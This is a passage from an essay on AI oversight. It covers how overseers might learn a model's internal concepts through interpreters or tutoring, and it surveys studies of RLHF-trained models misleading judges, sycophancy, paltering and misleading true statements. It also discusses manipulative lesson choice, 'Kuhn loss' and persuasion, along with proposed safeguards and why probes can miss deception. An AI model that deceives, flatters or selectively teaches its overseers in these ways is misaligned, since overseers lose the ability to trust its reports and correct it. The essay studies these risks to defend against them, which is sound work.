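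Sauer's experience was not unusual for this material. For *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) had an AI read the proofs in each of 38 prominent families separately and pick out the new devices. Some seemed to have no precedent, but a recurring pattern was the use of an established method in a new setting, and none amounted to a new foundational theory. These judgements are provisional because Xie did not verify the proofs. If they are roughly right, mathematicians are struggling to absorb work that mostly uses concepts they already have, and would presumably need longer to absorb concepts that only machines have.

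Better writing would reduce some of the delay, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* OpenAI has promised it for future releases. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari wants journals to put more weight on exposition and ideas, and wants students to get more practice in explaining mathematics. But Hadari and Koberda distinguish understanding a result from making sense of it, by which they mean fitting whole bodies of new work into the rest of mathematics and revising both as needed. They expect this to be even slower. An overseer who had just learned 200 new concepts would likewise have to fit them into what she already knew and revise both as needed.

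### A few interpreters for many overseers

The obvious way to reduce training is to teach a few people well and let everyone else consult them. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how this works between groups of human specialists. He calls the language that develops around a skilled activity its practice language, and argues that an outsider can learn to speak it without learning to do the work. Collins spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves and, without becoming one, learned to discuss their field well enough that physicists could not reliably tell his answers from a colleague's.

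This is encouraging for lexicon learning, because an interpreter would need to follow the model's distinctions and discuss a plan in terms of them, but would not need to compute what the model computes. Collins describes one arrangement, resembling an embassy, in which one member of a group learns another group's language and represents it to the rest. But he also thinks that people acquire a practice language by spending a long time among its speakers, and that much of what they pick up is tacit. A model's internal variables have no speakers, though interpreters could at least talk to one another, compare cases and correct one another's mistakes. They would have to keep testing themselves against the model, or their shared usage might gradually drift away from its distinctions.

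If 200 overseers each had to spend 1,000 hours relearning concepts every seven weeks, they would spend 200,000 hours in total. Twenty specialists who divided the concepts among themselves would spend 1,000 hours in total, or 50 each, however many overseers they served. Each specialist would then have 230 hours left for consultations, or 4,600 hours across the group. That would give each overseer 23 hours with a specialist, or a little over three hours a week.

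In those hours, the overseer gets a translation. If the model's category has no English equivalent, the interpreter has to choose the closest phrase or explain at length, and the overseer loses whatever the phrase leaves out. She still gains something over a trained reporter, because an interpreter can tell her when no English word quite fits and can answer follow-up questions. But she can't check the answers against the model herself. So for everyone except the 20 specialists, lexicon learning becomes translation again, with a person as the reporter.

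This dependence already exists in mathematics. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Everyone else has to wait for their verdict. A blog post, *Getting Access*, complains that the group is keeping the proofs secret for its own use, but outsiders cannot confirm or rule this out. Developers may also choose the interpreters. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, pointed out that Anthropic pays mathematicians to write up its models' solutions and so chooses who writes the paper.

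An interpreter may not fully understand the material either. Alpöge is the natural person to explain the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and intends to do so. But IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he acknowledged only limited mastery of some of the mathematics. If his explanation is wrong, his readers can still rely on the Lean check, but an overseer would have nothing similar to rely on if her interpreter's account of a plan were wrong.

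The overseer could get a second opinion from someone who had learned the same concepts separately, which would double the hours spent on learning. As with Kuhn's two classrooms, interpreters trained on different examples will probably agree about ordinary plans even if one of them has misunderstood a concept, so the overseer should save her three hours a week for unusual plans.

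## How each goal can be exploited to mislead overseers

A second opinion protects an overseer from an interpreter's honest mistakes, but it protects her less if training has rewarded the system itself for misleading people. This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to mislead anyone. If developers reward answers that people approve of, and people approve of some wrong answers, training will strengthen whatever produces those wrong answers.

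### Answers that win approval

When the goal is translation, a reporter can mislead the overseer by telling her what she is ready to accept. The human simulator does this by repeating what she would have believed anyway. A reporter trained on her approval may also learn to use arguments to convince her of things she would otherwise have doubted.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common late stage of training. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The study used two small language models. One answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice.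 It was trained once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two easy tests, which imitated how people check code.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run them. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. Training hardly changed how often the outputs were right, but the judges approved more of them, including more of the wrong ones.

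| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the first model was better at inventing quotations or picking ones that supported its answer, and it no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed.

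For a while this was the standard example of approval teaching a model to deceive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, have since found serious faults in the set-up. During training, the language model received only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. It could not determine which answers were correct, and the language model seldom could, so training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues fixed the version with the general reward model by supplying the full stories, and also switched to a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of correctness. They fixed only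 one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues replied that judges with limited information are realistic.

The critics seem right about ordinary training, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. But the owner of the vault is in the position of a judge who has not read the story, so the faulty experiment may be a better model of her situation than the repaired one. The difference is that the experiment's language model was usually bluffing, because it had not read enough of the story to know the answer, whereas the predictor knows where the diamond is.

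*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that usually had the facts. It advised shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. Depending on the trial, it had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it did not, or no information either way. Training on users' immediate satisfaction raised the rate at which the assistant claimed the feature was there despite information to the contrary from 11.8% to 67.9%. Where it had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The study also measured the model's beliefs by the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. It concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This is close to the failure people worry about in the vault example, although the models were small and the reward was cruder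 than the ones most developers use.

Removing approval from the last stage of training would probably not be enough, because a reporter built from a language model may already tend to agree with people before anyone trains it to report. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each stage of training in three families of open models. After instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, sycophancy was already at least 92% as high as it was after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This need not conflict with the shopping result, because Liang and colleagues rewarded the satisfaction of the person being advised, and the open models' developers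 did not.

Overseers can't rely on their own impressions to catch sycophancy. Earlier studies summarised in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A more mechanical check tests whether an answer depends on the overseer's opinion. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a case in which a user thought it wrong not to tip when collecting food and asked a model whether it agreed. The model answered yes in four of five samples, but no in 14 of 15 when the question left out the user's opinion. Researchers can ask the model whether the opinion made a difference and score its reply against these counts, without having to decide whether it is wrong not to tip. The method catches only answers that vary with what the overseer says, so a reporter that gave everyone the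 same false reassurance would pass.

### True statements and familiar words

A reporter can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose the overseer asks how the night went, and the reporter answers that the doors locked on time, no alarm sounded, and the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal. All of this can be true even when a robber has taken the diamond. If the reporter can find reassuring truths like these about any plan, they give the overseer no reason to approve a particular one.

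Liang and colleagues call this paltering, and in their shopping test its frequency rose by 57.8% after training on satisfaction. They estimated that the harm paltering did to users' choices nearly doubled and came to exceed the harm from claims with no evidence behind them. Paltering rose much less on two other sets of questions, by 7.9% and 4.1%. These counts are uncertain because an AI judge made them, and the people whose verdicts were used to check the judge agreed only slightly with one another about which answers were misleading.

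Narrow questions help against paltering. "Is the diamond in the vault?" gives a reporter fewer true statements to choose from than "How did the night go?" But the reporter might still use a word differently from the overseer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists keep many of their old words through a revolution but use them in slightly different senses. A reporter might do something similar with "secure". If every secure diamond in its training data was also one that no alarm had reported missing, it could use "secure" to mean "not reported missing" and never disagree with a label. This would be harder to notice than the strange use of "overshadow" in reasoning traces, because "the diamond is secure" is exactly what the overseer expects to read.

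She could ask about a consequence in different words, such as what a guard would touch if he reached for the pedestal. The reporter would then have to contradict its earlier answer, admit the theft, or use "touch" in a changed sense too. Each additional question makes it harder to deceive her consistently. A human simulator would still pass them all, because it can work out what a deceived person would expect the guard to touch.

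### Lessons chosen by the teacher

Under lexicon learning, the system can similarly mislead the overseer if it teaches her itself or supplies the cases from which someone else teaches her. Suppose one of the predictor's variables marks "calm nights", on which nothing further will happen in the vault. Most calm nights are uneventful throughout, but on a few the robber came early and has already left. The system teaches the overseer the category with 40 examples, all from uneventful nights. Every example is correct, and she learns to pick out calm nights, but she also comes to believe that the diamond is safe on them.

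The order of the lessons also matters, for the reason Kuhn gave in his story of two mechanics classrooms. If the overseer first learns "calm" as a word for nights on which nothing goes missing, a calm night with an empty pedestal will look like a contradiction, and she may decide that the report of the empty pedestal is wrong. If she first learns to recognise calm nights from sensor readings, she can treat their safety as a generalisation and give it up when the pedestal turns out to be empty. A teacher who chooses the order can therefore influence which beliefs the overseer will later be willing to question.

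A teacher can also leave out a concept altogether, and an overseer who has studied all the others has no obvious way to notice that one is missing.

The usual test of a lesson measures how often the learner agrees with the system, so it would not expose any of this. Suppose a second overseer has learned about the early thefts, and she and the first each sort 100 new nights into calm and not calm. Both match the predictor on all 100, so they get the same score, even though only the second knows that a calm night can follow a theft. If the system deliberately mislabelled three nights, the overseer who understood the category might score 97 while the one who had learned to copy the system scored 100. Mistakes in human labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator in the same way. Plug-in evaluation and the chess study, which scored agreement with AlphaZero, both have this weakness.

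### Kuhn loss

Even an accurate lesson can leave an overseer unable to state an objection she would once have made. Historians of science call a version of this Kuhn loss. When one theory replaces another, problems that the older theory treated as vital may disappear or come to seem unscientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which many of his contemporaries rejected because it did not explain why bodies attract each other. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to explain this. Once physicists had accepted Newton's theory, they stopped regarding the question as legitimate. The question returned more than two centuries later with general relativity, which answered it.

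Suppose the system that runs the vault classifies its contents by "holdings", and treats two sets of objects as the same holdings if they have the same total value and the same risk of theft. The overseer learns this concept, which makes the system's plans much easier to follow. One plan exchanges the diamond for a ruby of equal value. She asks whether the holdings are intact, and they are. She could still ask about the diamond, but asking about one particular stone now seems as pointless as asking a bank which of its banknotes are hers. If the diamond was her grandmother's, the exchange is a real loss to her, but she has no reason to mention it when she thinks in terms of holdings.

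Losing a question can be harmless, as it was when chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston charcoal contains. But a lost question may look equally pointless to the people who have lost it whether it rested on a mistake, as that one did, or was a good question that the new theory could not answer, like the one about gravity. A manipulative system could exploit this by teaching the classification in which its plans look best. The overseer could not reject the classification for that reason alone, because an honest system's plans would probably also look best in the concepts the system used to make them.

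This kind of loss occurs only in lexicon learning. A translating reporter may give a false answer to "Is my grandmother's diamond still there?", but the overseer will keep asking that question.

### Models that teach by conversation

Human researchers chose what the grandmasters studied because AlphaZero could not talk, but a language model could do the teaching itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a model helps a person understand it over a long conversation. The model tracks what the person knows and where she is confused, and uses this to choose what to explain next. She in turn comes to understand the model better. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine the model's internal parts.

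In one imagined example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. It designs puzzles just beyond her ability and answers her questions as she goes, whereas the grandmasters in the chess study could not ask about their examples.

The picture of the learner is also the most worrying part. A tutor that can tell what a student doesn't understand can explain it to her, but a manipulative tutor could use the same information to choose omissions she won't notice. Kim and colleagues concede that their method is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, for which they recommend inspective methods. A conversation may miss important behaviours that a systematic examination would find. They add that even a well-meaning model's picture of the user may affect its behaviour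 in subtle and undesirable ways. They want people to use the method now, while models mostly cooperate, to understand as much as possible before that changes.

Auditing such lessons would be hard. Each overseer's replies shape the lesson, so no two overseers receive the same one, and Kim and colleagues expect this to make controlled comparisons very difficult. They suggest asking the model for a written summary at the end, which the overseer's colleagues could discuss and correct. This would help against misunderstandings, but a manipulative model could make the summary misleading too.

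One proposed method for studying models that may be deceptive is "open-model surgery". Researchers would disable some of a model's connections or strengthen some of its activations while talking to it, and ask it to explain the changes in its behaviour, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery to find out what each region does. A model that meant to deceive the researchers would have to keep its explanations consistent with the evidence they were producing as it spoke.

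They offer this as a hypothetical example and report no trial of it. Gurnee and colleagues have already done parts of it by swapping a model's internal directions. Researchers would still have to learn how to interpret the model's explanations. After one of these swaps, the model called a Spanish passage French, which was wrong but showed no sign of dishonesty. So when an explanation contradicts the evidence, the model may be lying, or it may only lack access to the process it was asked to explain.

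### What persuasion experiments add

Whether a model could talk an overseer into a bad classification depends partly on how persuasive models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first experiment, each listener rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, members of the public moved listeners' ratings by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13.

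The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points. Their disadvantage vanished only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. These limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. In the last experiment, listeners could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

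These results are only indirect evidence about teaching concepts. The AI had instructions to persuade, the subject was usually politics, and listeners had short conversations with strangers and no reason to test what they heard. An overseer would study for months and could run the model to check her understanding. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners from the policy experiments again five to ten months later. A concept that someone uses every day might last longer than an opinion about policy, but these experiments didn't test that.

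The findings about accuracy are more relevant. The share of false claims in a conversation was barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. False claims were also as strongly correlated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. An overseer's feeling that she has learned something is therefore poor evidence that what she learned is true. Limiting the length and pace of a model's messages would reduce this risk, and Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that it makes AI less persuasive. It would probably slow honest teaching too, since listeners felt they learned less from the restricted AI.

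### Safeguards against a manipulative teacher

The best-supported safeguard is to make overseers predict outcomes that the model does not control, and then show them what happened. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the conversations gave them no useful sense of which assistant to trust, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

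Feedback gives much less protection against a teacher that is honest at first and deceives only when it matters. In one of the experiments, an assistant gave some participants four correct answers and then argued for a false one. Their confidence moved towards the false answer by about 46 points on average. This group had only 24 people, and the last question was the one each of them had been least sure about. Still, people may believe a system's answer to a question they can't check because it has answered checkable questions correctly.

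An overseer can reduce this danger by choosing which cases to check only after the system has committed to its answers. The check must also be independent of the video. Someone has to open the vault and examine the stone, because predicting the video correctly does not show that the system is right about the stone. The method fails for the most dangerous plans, since the overseer would have to carry them out to learn the outcome.

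Schut and colleagues partly tested teaching from a model's internals instead of its own account when they took chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations and chose the examples by a fixed procedure. But AlphaZero had learned only to win at chess, so nothing had rewarded it for misleading a student. With the predictor, an overseer could draw examples at random from all the nights on which the "calm" variable was high. If 3% of those nights followed an early theft, 40 random examples would have about a 70% chance of including at least one such night, and 100 examples about a 95% chance. She would also need a trustworthy record of what happened each night to recognise the thefts.

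Examining a model's internals doesn't reveal everything, either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own approval-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing, perhaps because that model had no internal record that its programs were wrong. An overseer who sees no sign of deception inside a model can't easily tell whether the model is honest, mistaken, or deceptive in a way her tools miss.

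One proposal is to have several models each teach the same part of the subject to a different overseer, then have the overseers compare their verdicts on unusual nights. Disagreement would show them where to look, though two honest models may also divide the same nights differently. Agreement would be weaker evidence because models share habits, and models that favour the same reassuring examples would mislead all the overseers in the same direction. For example, the word "lack" worked as a request for brevity on two of Google's models, and all three model families that Yang and colleagues tested were already sycophantic before preference training.

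The last safeguard, also a proposal, is meant to counter Kuhn loss by keeping some overseers who have not learned the new lexicon. Someone who has never heard of "holdings" will still ask where the diamond is. But she has to rely on translated reports, which can mislead her through selective content or words whose meanings have shifted, and she will object to many good plans because they make no sense to her. Newton's critics were in a similar position. They were right that his theory left the cause of gravity unexplained, but physics would have suffered if they could have blocked it for that reason. Perhaps an untaught overseer should be entitled to an answer but not a veto. When she alone objects to a plan, her colleagues have to work out whether she has failed to follow the new concepts or they have stopped seeing a real problem. To settle this, they will need an outcome that both sides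 can observe.
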